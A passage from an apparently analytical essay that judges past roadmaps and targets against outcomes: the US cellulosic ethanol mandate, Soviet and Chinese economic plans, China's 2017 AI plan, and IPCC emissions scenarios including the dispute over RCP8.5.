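In 2022 the supply of cellulosic biofuel was about 4% of the volume set in the law, and little of that was ethanol. The EPA had begun in 2014 to count gas from landfills and similar sources as cellulosic biofuel, and this gas made up nearly all of the later supply. Production of cellulosic ethanol never got far above 10 million gallons a year in the 2010s. The chemical company DuPont opened a 30-million-gallon plant in Iowa in 2015 and closed it two years later.

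The EPA set the final requirements for 2013 and 2014 after each year had ended, so their close match with supply isn't evidence of good forecasting. Its actual forecasts were far too optimistic, and companies met the requirements for 2010 to 2012 largely by buying waiver credits from the government instead of fuel. In January 2013 a federal appeals court threw out the 2012 requirement, ruling that the EPA had to aim for accuracy and could not inflate its projection to encourage the industry.

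The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2016) notes that the law required companies to use renewable fuel but did not explicitly require anyone to produce it. This was part of the trouble, because refiners had to buy a fuel that no other company had to invent. Congress hoped the requirement would guarantee demand and attract investors, but investors could see that the EPA would cut the requirement whenever production fell short.

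The same law also allowed for up to 15 billion gallons a year of ordinary corn ethanol by 2015, and American distillers produced almost that much, more than twice their output in 2007. They already had a working process and a fast-growing industry, which the mandate could help expand. Making ethanol from straw still required a cheap way to break the straw down, which the mandate could not supply.

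### Why the dates failed

The parts of these plans that extended an existing trend were much more accurate than the parts that needed something new. Corn ethanol and the number of processors in a parallel computer grew roughly as planned, but the dates for cheap cellulosic fuel and for machines that understand speech were not based on any measured trend. Planners often seem to have set the date to match the length of the programme, as when MITI scheduled a reasoning computer for the end of its ten-year project.

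A trend in one part of a roadmap can also make the whole plan look better founded than it is. The hardware dates for brain emulation are exact years derived from decades of data on computer prices, but they only mark when a computer could run a model that nobody knows how to build. A reader who remembers "human brain, 2019" has mistaken a conditional claim about hardware for a predicted date of the invention.

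Technologies that arrive earlier than expected are easy to overlook. Nobody at the 2007 nanotechnology workshops set a date for neural networks that predict protein shapes, so no one recorded a milestone that came early. Most of these five programmes are also well known partly because they disappointed people. In Mullins's broader sample, about one in six expert forecasts came true within the margin, a low rate, but higher than these five programmes alone would suggest.

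Some research programmes with deadlines do finish on time. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read human DNA in 15 years, and its leaders declared it complete in 2003, two years early. But its scientists already had a method for reading DNA and needed to make it faster and cheaper, so the project resembles corn ethanol, an established technology, more than cellulosic ethanol.

### Whether the roadmaps directed research anyway

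Supporters of all these programmes have argued that the dates matter less than the work they inspired. This is close to the National Research Council's test of whether a forecast improved decisions. Applying that test here means asking whether the useful work followed the plan, and whether it would have happened without the plan.

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is the strongest example of a roadmap producing the work it called for, because DARPA paid for that work directly. It funded the development of massively parallel computers, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used programme money to build a self-driving van, which a small neural network learned to steer in 1989. Few others would have paid for this work at the time. This assessment would be the same if the programme had never promised a date.

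The main argument for the Fifth Generation project is that it trained engineers. Watkins, citing a New York Times article from June 1992, repeats the claim that it trained "hundreds, perhaps thousands" of them in advanced computer science. Ishikawa's figure of around 100 staff makes the lower number easier to believe, unless one counts everyone at the companies involved. The project did direct research, but by committing its engineers to logic programming for ten years, it directed them away from the method that eventually worked. Its larger effect may have been to frighten the United States into paying for Strategic Computing.

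Roco (2015) lists DNA nanotechnology among the field's spin-offs, but the chemist Nadrian Seeman proposed building structures from DNA in 1982, long before either timetable. Paul Rothemund published his method for folding DNA into chosen shapes in 2006. Both men contributed to the 2007 roadmap, so it looks more like a record of what they were already doing than the cause of it. The government programme that Roco helped create deserves credit for spending billions of dollars on nanoscale research, but the money would have had the same effect without his four generations.

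The brain emulation roadmap cost very little, and researchers still use it. Zanichelli and colleagues took their distinction between simulation and emulation from it, and its list of requirements is still a fair guide to what is missing. But it seems to have mainly influenced how a small field describes its problems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and neuroscientists had reasons other than the roadmap to map fly brains.

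The argument that a missed target can still be useful because it encourages research is weakest for cellulosic ethanol. Congress intended its 2007 mandate to produce fuel in stated amounts, and it had other ways to pay for research. The mandate did create a market for landfill gas, which hardly anyone had in mind at the time, but refiners bought waiver credits because the fuel they were supposed to buy did not exist.

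## Targets issued as orders: Soviet and Chinese plans

The Soviet government, unlike the US Congress with cellulosic ethanol, could order a factory to produce almost anything, and it published the results. Its five-year plans are the best-documented roadmaps in which the planner commanded the producers and assessed the outcome. Chinese planners today leave far more to companies, but the government still often sets the target and measures the result.

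### How a five-year plan worked

Communist Party leaders set the priorities, and the state planning commission, Gosplan, turned them into numerical targets. According to Siegelbaum's *Year of Great Change*, Gosplan's economists started from the output they wanted in the fifth year. They then worked backwards to the investment and materials each sector would need every year, and from there to guidelines for each enterprise.

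In practice the chain of command was looser. Harrison (2006) explains in *Five-Year Plan* that only the yearly, quarterly and monthly plans had real force. Gosplan balanced supply and demand for only a few broad groups of goods and left the ministries to decide which factory would make what and for whom. Officials constantly revised these plans and never finalised most of the detailed ones. They sometimes agreed on secondary targets after they knew the results.

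The first plan, which ran from October 1928, changed both before and after its adoption. In spring 1929 Gosplan offered two versions, and the party chose the more ambitious "optimal" one, in which investment would rise by 228% over five years instead of 151%. Within about a year the leaders had raised the coal target from 75 million tonnes to between 95 and 105 million. They also raised the pig iron target from 10 million tonnes to 17 million and decided to finish the five-year plan in four years. Soviet History Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000) puts pig iron output at only 16.4 million tonnes in 1949, although the war had set the industry back by several years.

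Lewin argues in *The Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* that these changes destroyed whatever consistency the original plan had. By February 1930 a senior planner was asking what would happen to the five-year plan. His colleagues needed one to work out their yearly figures, but they never got a replacement.

### What the first plan achieved

The table compares the optimal targets with output in 1932, when the government declared the plan complete. Fuels and metals are in millions of tonnes, and electricity is in billions of kilowatt-hours.

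| Product | 1927/28 | Optimal target for 1932/33 | Output in 1932 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 35.5 | 75 | 64.4 | 86% |
| Oil | 11.6 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 99% |
| Pig iron | 3.3 | 10 | 6.2 | 62% |
| Steel | 4.3 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 57% |
| Electricity | 5.0 | 22 | 13.5 | 61% |

The comparison is slightly harsh, because the targets were for the year ending in September 1933. Coal passed its target in 1933, pig iron in 1934, and steel and electricity in 1935. A delay of one or two years is short compared with the delays for most of the inventions and power stations in earlier sections, so by this measure the plan was a fairly good roadmap for heavy industry.

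The first Soviet five-year plan was a very poor forecast of almost everything else. In January 1933 the government announced that industry had reached 93.7% of its target. Lewin compares this with the results for other targets, using official figures. Labour productivity had risen by 41%, against a target of 110%. Industrial costs were meant to fall by 35% but rose, and real wages were meant to rise by 69% but fell.

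Even the claim about industry depended on how officials counted. Hunter (1973), in *The Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, reproduces an official index that puts industrial output in 1932 at 202, with 1928 as 100. The plan's target for that year was 194, so by this index industry beat it. The American economist Warren Nutter built another index from the output of individual products, which put 1932 at 140. Hunter notes that other reasonable price weights would give faster growth than Nutter found, but that no Western researcher had reproduced the official figure.

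Part of the official growth came from relabelling. *Some Details of Growth* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) describes how statisticians under pressure to show rapid growth reclassified small workshops as large-scale industry. They counted every state-owned bakery as large, for example, whatever its size. Large-scale industry made 23.6 million pairs of boots and shoes in 1928 and 79.5 million in 1933, almost exactly the 80 million in the optimal plan. Over the same period small workshops nearly stopped making shoes, and total output fell from 103 million pairs to 90 million.

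From late 1929 the Soviet government forced peasants into collective farms, and in 1930 and 1931 it deported about 1.8 million people as "kulaks", or supposedly rich peasants. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. According to Hunter, farm output by 1933 was 18% below its 1928 level, whereas the planners had expected it to be 55% above. The state kept taking grain to feed the cities and to export. Most estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932 and 1933 fall between 5.5 and 8 million, with the worst losses in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Harrison names the rush to industrialise as one cause of the famine, because it stripped the countryside of food.

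### Whether the targets were ever possible

The famine and the world depression disrupted the plan, so its failure doesn't prove that the targets were impossible in 1929. Hunter tested whether they were possible with linear programming, in which a computer searches for any combination of outputs within set limits. He divided the economy into six sectors and took the limits from the plan itself. They included the factories and equipment of 1928, the materials each sector needed, the time required to build new capacity and the planned 43% rise in household consumption.

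Hunter found that the economy could not have met all the targets together, even in eight years instead of five. Without the promise of steadily rising consumption, it could have met the others in five years, but household consumption would have had to fall by about a quarter in the first year and stay low until the last year. Hunter considered this politically impossible. His model also made the plan look more feasible than it was, because it treated all capacity within a sector as interchangeable, so that a textile mill could in effect make steel.

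Davies and Wheatcroft, in *Further Thoughts on the First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, replied that Hunter had been unfair in two ways. The planners expected the cost of industrial investment to fall by 33.5%, compared with 22.9% for industrial production in general, so their money would have bought more capacity than he assumed. He had also applied the building times of new factories to all investment, including extensions and machinery, which usually take less time. The targets may therefore have been compatible with one another.

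Davies and Wheatcroft still considered the plan quite unfeasible because it rested on fantastic assumptions. The planners had fixed output and investment first, then worked out how much productivity would have to rise and costs would have to fall to pay for them. Lewin quotes a 1928 letter from Valerian Kuibyshev, the head of industry, to his wife. Kuibyshev could not make the figures balance and refused to cut investment, so he would take on "an almost unmanageable task in the realm of lowering costs". Checking a roadmap's numbers against one another is of little use when planners can close any gap by assuming higher productivity.

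The planners made the optimal version conditional on five good harvests in a row, more foreign trade and credit, a sharp improvement in productivity and costs, and a smaller share of spending on defence. None of these conditions held, so the plan was never tested as a conditional claim. Lewin doubts that the planners took the conditions seriously, since nobody in Russia would have hoped for five good harvests running.

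Some Soviet planners said privately or internally that they expected much less than the plan promised. In February 1929 the economist Vladimir Bazarov warned Gosplan's leadership that the programme would take "seven if not ten years". His seven-year estimate was right for steel and electricity. But Gosplan's preface to the published plan, translated in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, claimed "complete unity" among the country's planners, and the police arrested Bazarov in 1930. Another leading planner, Stanislav Strumilin, said his colleagues preferred to "stand for higher tempos rather than sit [in prison] for lower ones". The published targets are therefore poor evidence of how well Soviet economists could forecast.

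### Why later plans did better

Nutter and colleagues compared planned and actual Soviet output for several dozen products, weighting each by the value added in making it. Industry produced 74% of the planned total in 1932, measured against the lower of the two 1929 versions of the plan. It produced 76% in 1937, 94% in 1950 and 99% in 1955.

Planners had become less ambitious. The optimal version of the first plan called for industrial output to grow by 185% in five years, while the goal for 1951 to 1955 was about 70%. Harrison gives this as one of three reasons for the improvement. Producers could also bargain a difficult target down while the plan was running, and they could push up the supposedly fixed prices that planners used to value output, so that the same goods counted for more.

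The economist Eugène Zaleski, who compared Soviet plans with their results up to 1952, concluded that a single coherent plan passed down from the centre was a myth. He found that officials kept changing a series of overlapping plans and reconciled them only after they had come into force. Zaleski, as quoted by Harrison, described the longest-range plans as "visions of growth". A target revised late is easy to meet, as with the EPA's 2013 requirement for cellulosic fuel.

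Results also varied widely between sectors, despite the high averages. In 1950, metals and fuels were above plan, but civilian machinery reached only 72% of its target and consumer goods 91%.

#### The ratchet

Planners didn't know how much a factory could produce, and its managers had good reason not to tell them. Gosplan usually set targets by adding a little to the latest result, which Soviet officials called planning "from the achieved level". Economists call the effect a ratchet, because a good result raises the next target.

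Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a month and its target is 100. If it makes 120, the manager earns one bonus, but the next target might be 123, which the factory can't reach. If it makes 102, it reports 102% fulfilment and leaves 15% of its capacity idle, but the next target might be only 105, and the manager can keep earning bonuses for years. Managers who hide their capacity would therefore tend to produce a long run of results just above 100%, so such a run is weak evidence of the planners' foresight. Harrison reports that reforms in the 1960s and 1970s tried to reward honest reporting but achieved almost nothing, because managers expected planners to use the truth against them.

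#### False reports

When a target was out of reach, officials could make up the result. Khanin (2022), in *From realism to utopia*, traces this to the start of the first plan. The country was short of ten out of eleven building materials needed for the 1928/29 construction programme, and the average shortage was 12.5%. Khanin infers that builders had to falsify their reports and that statisticians had to overlook this.

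A later case, in Ryazan province south-east of Moscow, is better documented. In 1959 its party secretary, Alexei Larionov, promised to triple meat deliveries to the state in one year. Local officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding animals, took livestock from private households, and bought meat in other provinces to deliver as their own. In December they reported success, and Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. The next year deliveries fell to about a fifth of the amount he had claimed, and he died in September 1960, apparently by suicide. Much of the meat was real, so an inspector weighing it at the warehouse would have confirmed most of the report.

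### The promises of 1961

In 1961, under Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party adopted a twenty-year programme. It promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per person by 1970 and would largely have built a communist society by 1980. The party also published production goals for both years. Gas is in billions of cubic metres, and the other units are as before.

| Product | Goal for 1970 | Output in 1970 | Goal for 1980 | Output in 1980 |
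|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 145 | 116 | 250 | 148 |
| Oil | 390 | 353 | 690–710 | 603 |
| Coal | 686–700 | 624 | 1,180–1,200 | 716 |
| Gas | 310–325 | 198 | 680–720 | 435 |
| Electricity | 900–1,000 | 741 | 2,700–3,000 | 1,294 |

Industry missed all ten goals, even on official figures. Steel output in 1980 barely exceeded the goal for 1970. The electricity goals seem to have come from extending the trend of the 1950s. Output had grown from 91 billion kilowatt-hours in 1950 to 292 billion in 1960, and at that rate it would have reached almost exactly 3,000 billion by 1980. The 1950s were a poor guide because industry was still recovering from the war and could draw millions of workers from the countryside.

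The government never had to announce most of these failures, because it replaced the goals. In 1966 a new five-year plan lowered the 1970 oil goal from the party programme's 390 million tonnes to between 345 and 355 million. Output of 353 million tonnes therefore counted as a success, although it was 9% below the original goal. In 1986 the party adopted a new edition of the programme without the old dates.

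### Chinese plans

China copied Soviet planning in the 1950s and repeated its worst failure on a larger scale. In August 1958 the leadership ordered steel output to double that year, to 10.7 million tonnes. Peasants melted down tools and pots in backyard furnaces, and the government reported 11.1 million tonnes, of which about 3 million were useless. Local officials also competed to report record harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes and later cut the figure to 200 million, but by then it had already taken grain from villages based on the inflated reports. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million.

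Since 2006, Chinese plans have separated "binding" targets, which officials must meet, from "expected" ones, which the government hopes markets will deliver. This is close to the distinction between a target and a forecast.

Binding targets can still distort behaviour. In 2010 some local governments in China cut off electricity to factories and homes to meet a target for energy use per unit of GDP, and some of the factories switched to diesel generators. The government can also change the measure. After China fell behind on its target to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 13.5% between 2020 and 2025, the government began to report a version of the measure that left out renewable and nuclear energy, as well as fuel used as a raw material.

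#### Wind and solar power

In December 2020 President Xi Jinping promised that China would have more than 1,200 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030. It passed that level in July 2024, more than six years early.

The target was cautious, although building this much was impressive. China had about 535 GW at the end of 2020, so it needed to add about 67 GW a year to meet the target. It had added an average of 72 GW a year over the previous five years, and about 120 GW in 2020 alone, when developers rushed to finish wind farms before a subsidy ended. At the five-year average, China would have reached the target in early 2030, and at the 2020 pace, in mid-2026. In effect, the government promised that annual additions would not fall much, similar to the flat lines in the IEA's solar projections.

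The next target follows the same pattern. In September 2025 Xi promised 3,600 GW by 2035. China already had about 1,700 GW, so it needs to add roughly 185 GW a year, about half of what it added in 2024. The target is more likely to be a minimum that the government is sure of reaching than a forecast that construction will fall by half.

Chinese planners have missed targets for technologies that are harder to build. They aimed to have 58 GW of nuclear power in operation by 2020 but had about 50 GW. Capacity can also be a misleading measure of success. In 2016, Chinese grid operators turned away about 17% of the power that wind farms could have produced.

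#### Made in China 2025

In 2015 the Chinese government published *Made in China 2025*, a plan for more advanced manufacturing in ten industries. One aim was for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of essential components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. An expert committee wrote an accompanying roadmap with many more detailed goals.

The results are mixed. The roadmap's target was for Chinese brands to sell 3 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars a year by 2025, and they passed that number in 2022. The most prominent failure is in chips, where the goal was to meet 70% of China's demand from domestic production by 2025, but most outside estimates put the share below a third. The state aircraft maker Comac planned to deliver 75 of its C919 airliners in 2025 but delivered fewer than 20.

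In 2024 Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* counted more than 260 goals and judged that China had achieved 86% of them. That figure gives a minor goal the same weight as self-sufficiency in chips, arguably the most important goal in the plan. American export controls made advanced chips harder to produce from 2022, so the missed chip goal partly reflects a failure to foresee how other countries would react. The plan had helped to provoke that reaction, and Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning the plan in 2018.

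#### The 2017 AI plan

The Chinese government's plan for artificial intelligence, published in July 2017, set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020, China's AI was to match the world's most advanced, and its core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, China was to lead the world in some AI technologies and applications, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan.

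The industry reached both sums on time. Estimates for 2020 range from about 150 billion yuan to more than 300 billion, depending on which companies count as core AI, so the industry either barely reached the first sum or doubled it. State-linked researchers put the industry at more than 500 billion yuan in 2022, three years before the second sum was due. Much of the later growth came from large language models, which the planners, like almost everyone else in 2017, did not foresee.

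The technical milestones are too vague to grade. In 2020 Chinese companies were among the best in the world at face recognition, but the leading language model was GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI. The grade therefore depends on which field the grader picks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, which is good evidence that China had nearly caught up in an important area. But a goal of leading in "some" technologies would have been easy to meet even without that model.

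### When the planner does the grading

China's early success in meeting its wind and solar goals shows little foresight, because continuing at the previous pace would have been enough. The goal of selling 3 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2025 deserves more credit, because Chinese companies sold only about 330,000 in 2015 and needed growth of about 25% a year to reach it. But the government was paying buyers large subsidies, so the result owes more to execution than to prediction.

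A report that a target was met is most trustworthy when outsiders can count the result. They can find solar farms in satellite images and compare official capacity with panel sales, so there is little doubt that China passed 1,200 GW. Nobody can check the value of a "core AI industry" or Soviet output in roubles this way. AI companies' announcements that they have reached their own milestones call for the same caution.

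Official output data can still be useful when official claims about fulfilling the plan are unreliable. Nutter and colleagues relied heavily on the Soviet government's own figures for tonnes of steel and metres of cloth, which were harder to inflate than totals in roubles. By their figures, Soviet industry in 1932 achieved about 63% of the optimal targets the government had adopted, not the official 93.7%.

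## IPCC emissions scenarios compared with actual emissions

The researchers who write emissions scenarios for climate science insist that the scenarios are not forecasts, but governments have relied on them for more than thirty years to judge how much warming to expect. Actual emissions have stayed near the middle of most sets of scenarios, partly because errors cancelled out. The highest and lowest scenarios have been much less accurate.

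### The scenario families

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments every six or seven years. Climate models can't predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so researchers supply them with several possible emissions paths, called scenarios, usually up to 2100. A new set of scenarios has replaced the old one every few years.

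| Family | Year | Contents | Climate policy | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1990 | Four scenarios | In two of the four | Above the whole range after 2000 |
| IS92 | 1992 | Six scenarios | None | Near the middle |
| SRES | 2000 | Six main scenarios | None | Within the range |
| RCP | 2011 | Four levels of heating | Needed for the lowest | Within the range |
| SSP | 2017 | Five storylines, combined with levels of heating | None in the baselines | Within the range, but growth near the low end by 2018 |
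| CMIP7 | 2026 | Seven scenarios | Weakened, frozen or strengthened | Too early to tell |

The IS92 scenarios varied population, income and fossil fuel supplies. Researchers based the SRES scenarios on stories about the future, such as a world that splits into competing regions. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) have no stories, and each is named after the extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100, so RCP8.5 means 8.5 watts per square metre. The later Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are also based on stories, and SSP5-8.5 combines the fifth story, growth based on fossil fuels, with the RCP8.5 level of heating.

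The scenarios have no assigned probabilities. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that estimating probabilities depends on subjective judgements about which researchers disagree. They require only that every scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible.

### How errors can cancel

The Kaya identity splits CO₂ emissions into four factors:

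CO₂ = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO₂ / energy)

The second factor is income per person, the third is energy intensity and the fourth is carbon intensity. The formula is true by definition, because everything on the right except CO₂ cancels out. For small changes, the growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions.

Suppose that in a scenario population grows by 1% a year, income per person grows by 3%, energy intensity falls by 2% and carbon intensity stays the same. Emissions then grow by about 2% a year. If income per person actually grows by 2% and energy intensity falls by 1%, emissions still match the scenario. But after 20 years people are 18% poorer than in the scenario, which matters if it was used to estimate whether poor countries could afford flood defences.

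Some of these errors cancel automatically because GDP is in the numerator of one factor and the denominator of the next. If modellers get population and energy use right but overestimate GDP by 10%, they will underestimate energy intensity by about 9%.

### Three decades of emissions

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compared the scenario families up to the SSPs with actual CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels and industry. These emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2018, close to the middle scenarios. The 1990 set failed because it had no high scenario, although emissions in its highest path grew by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, close to the actual 1.8%.

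Researchers have judged the scenarios differently depending on when they compared them with actual emissions. From 1999 to 2012, emissions grew quickly, especially in China and India, and ran between the middle and high scenarios. Some researchers then argued that the scenarios were too low. Between 2013 and 2016, growth fell below 1% a year and emissions returned to the middle of the scenario range. The main criticism then became that the scenarios were too high.

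The match in the world total hid large regional errors. Most scenarios overestimated emissions growth in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and IS92 and SRES underestimated it everywhere else. The scenarios count emissions where goods are made, not where people use them, so factories moving to poorer countries may explain part of these errors, but Pedersen and colleagues could not establish how much.

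The IS92 scenarios also overestimated the growth of energy from sources other than fossil fuels. They had it growing by 2.8 to 4.9% a year, but it actually grew by 1.7%, the same rate as fossil energy. This comparison is rough because the older scenario sets counted hydroelectric and nuclear power differently. Fossil fuels supplied about 82% of the world's energy throughout, so the carbon intensity of energy hardly changed. GDP grew by 2.8% a year and energy use by 1.7%, so falling energy intensity accounted for nearly all the gap between economic growth and emissions growth.

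Pedersen and colleagues accept that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and that a good match so far is weak evidence that the match will last. Their caution is welcome because one of them, Detlef van Vuuren, helped design several of the scenarios.

Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, found that emissions from energy grew more slowly between 2005 and 2017 than in 83% of the baselines collected for the IPCC's fifth assessment and 73% of the SSP baselines. Baselines are scenarios without new climate policies. The main reason for the difference was that income per person grew more slowly than projected. Population projections were about right. Projections of global energy intensity were too, but only because overestimates for the OECD offset underestimates for Africa, the Middle East and Latin America.

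The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 accounts for almost all of the error in projected income in OECD countries. It explains little of the error in developing regions, where growth fell short of projections by roughly one to three percentage points a year. Burgess and colleagues point to events there such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis. Modellers could not have predicted these particular events, but upheavals of some kind are normal, and smooth growth paths leave them out.

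Burgess and colleagues consider it unlikely that incomes will catch up with the scenario by 2040, but possible by 2100. If growth was one percentage point a year below the scenario's rate from 2005 to 2020, it would have to exceed that rate by 0.75 points a year to close the gap by 2040, or by 0.19 points a year to close it by 2100.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues started their comparison in 1990, so the boom of the 2000s offset the slower years, and they used a handful of representative scenarios. Burgess and colleagues started theirs in 2005 and counted how many scenarios in a much larger collection were too high. Their 83% is a share of the submitted scenarios rather than a probability. Modelling teams chose what to submit, and the figure would have changed if one team had submitted more slow-growth runs. Roger Pielke, a co-author of the Burgess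 study, is a long-standing critic of the high scenarios.

As with the IEA's solar projections, new policies explain only part of the gap. Slow income growth was another cause, and climate policy contributed little to it.

### The argument over RCP8.5

The researchers who developed RCP8.5 meant it as a very high baseline, around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, they stressed that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any scenario. Many scientists and journalists still came to call it "business as usual".

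The confusion over RCP8.5 was understandable. Burgess and colleagues note that the median baseline in the IPCC's own scenario collection was closer to RCP8.5 than to any of the other three RCPs. Researchers with limited computing time also tend to run one high and one low scenario. The IPCC's 2019 report on oceans and ice concentrated on RCP8.5 and RCP2.6. It avoided the phrase "business as usual", but readers could easily take RCP8.5 as the future without climate policy and the difference between the two scenarios as the benefit of acting.

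In *Emissions*, a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They argued that fossil fuel emissions had already dropped below the RCP8.5 path and that the gap would widen. They suggested RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 as more realistic baselines, with about 3°C of warming by 2100. The weakest part of RCP8.5 was its assumption about coal. In the high-emissions baselines, coal use per person grows several-fold by 2100, partly because the models assumed too high a price for solar power. The IEA expected coal use per person to fall even under current policies.

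The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020), contrasting Hausfather's 3°C with the 3 to 5°C usually cited from IPCC projections. Some of that range reflects uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to CO₂, which comparing emissions cannot resolve.

The main defence of RCP8.5 came that August from Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy, who wrote that if RCP8.5 did not exist, "we'd have to create it". Their institute, the Woodwell Climate Research Center, reports in its summary, *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5 and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

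Cumulative emissions are a sensible measure because they largely determine how much the planet warms, but they are a poor way to tell the scenarios apart after only 15 years. Schwalm and his colleagues calculated that pandemic restrictions lasting to the end of 2020 would cut emissions by 4.7 billion tonnes. That is more than a tenth of a year's emissions, but less than 1% of the total since 2005. The start of a lasting departure from RCP8.5 would also barely change the total.

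The claim about mid-century has a bigger problem. Burgess and colleagues found that it holds only if emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, are far higher than in any SSP scenario. These extra emissions make up for fossil fuel emissions that fall short of RCP8.5, so the match is another case of errors cancelling out.

Schwalm's group also argued that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks missing from the scenarios could push the world closer to RCP8.5, according to ICCI's summary, *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*. That is a good reason to study very high warming, but a poor defence of the scenario's emissions path, because carbon from permafrost could make the atmosphere resemble RCP8.5 without anyone burning the coal that the scenario assumes.

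### High emissions in the new scenarios

The newest scenarios largely settle the argument in favour of Hausfather and Peters. Climate research groups will run the scenarios for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), whose results feed into the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who published the design in April 2026, write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cite the falling cost of renewables, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions.

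Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the old and new scenarios using the same simple climate model.

| | SSP5-8.5 | New High scenario | New Medium scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ in 2100, billion tonnes a year | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total CO₂ from 2024 to 2100, billion tonnes | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,810 |
| Median warming in 2100 | 4.6°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, so the new set is the first to lower the top of the range by a large amount. It also no longer includes a baseline without climate policy. In the Medium scenario, governments keep the policies of 2025. In the High scenario, they abandon many of those policies, countries turn inward and the cost of renewables falls more slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that the High scenario is not business as usual.

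Lower emissions don't rule out extreme warming. Under the High scenario, the 5 to 95% range for warming in 2100 is 2.6 to 4.4°C, and there is about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C difference in projected warming between SSP5-8.5 and current policies. He argues that the rest, more than half, arose because the high scenario was never likely. He was a party to the dispute, and his estimate depends on what would have happened without that progress, which nobody can observe.

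The modellers also revised the scenarios' population and income assumptions. The middle storyline now projects a world population of 9.9 billion in 2100, a billion more than before, while income per person is 10 to 25% lower in most storylines. The lower income projections correct the kind of error that Burgess and colleagues found. Higher population and lower income per person partly offset each other in the Kaya identity.

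### Pathways that meet a climate goal

Mitigation pathways are normative scenarios designed to meet a temperature limit. The modellers implied that governments could follow them, without claiming that they would.

The lowest-emission scenarios required steep cuts almost immediately. According to the IPCC's 2018 report, keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no temporary overshoot required CO₂ emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. In SSP1-1.9, the lowest SSP scenario, CO₂ emissions fall from about 40 billion tonnes in 2020 to about 23 billion in 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 31 billion tonnes in 2025, but the world emitted a little over 40 billion. In the IPCC's 2022 report, greenhouse gas emissions in the 1.5°C pathways peaked before 2025, but actual emissions from energy set another record in 2024.

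These pathways also relied on removing CO₂ from the air. People can do this by planting forests, burning plants for energy and burying the CO₂, or filtering air with machines. The 2018 report put the amount removed at 100 to 1,000 billion tonnes over the century. In 2012, *Cumulative carbon as a policy framework for achieving climate stabilization* had already shown that keeping CO₂ below 400 parts per million this century would take long periods in which people removed more than they emitted. The concentration passed 400 within a few years.

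Many of the models discount future costs. At 5% a year, spending $100 to remove a tonne of CO2 in 65 years counts as only about $4 today, so much of the removal in their scenarios is left until the end of the century.

#### What each delay does

The longer the world delays cutting emissions, the faster it must cut them to meet the same temperature limit. From 2020 onward, the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes of CO₂ and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. With emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year, a straight-line decline starting in 2020 could take 25 years, reaching zero in 2045. If emissions first stay level for six years, they use up 240 billion tonnes of the total, leaving 13 years for the decline to zero.

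If the decline still takes 25 years but starts in 2026, emissions exceed the budget by 240 billion tonnes, which people would have to remove later. Each year of delay at current emissions adds another 40 billion tonnes. *Evaluating multiple emission pathways for fixed cumulative carbon dioxide emissions*, a 2016 modelling study, explores the same trade-off with cuts starting between 2020 and 2050. In some of its pathways, net removals reach 2 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100, or about 7 billion tonnes of CO₂.

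As with the IEA's net-zero roadmap, the final goals of successive scenario sets have stayed nearly the same while the routes to them have become harder. Warming reaches 1.8°C in 2100 in the new Low scenario, as in its predecessor SSP1-2.6, but according to Hausfather the new scenario has faster emissions cuts late in the century and more carbon removal. The new Very Low scenario ends near 1.5°C, like SSP1-1.9, but first peaks at around 1.8°C.

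| New scenario | Warming in 2100 | CO₂ removed from 2024 to 2150, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Very Low | 1.6°C | 655 |
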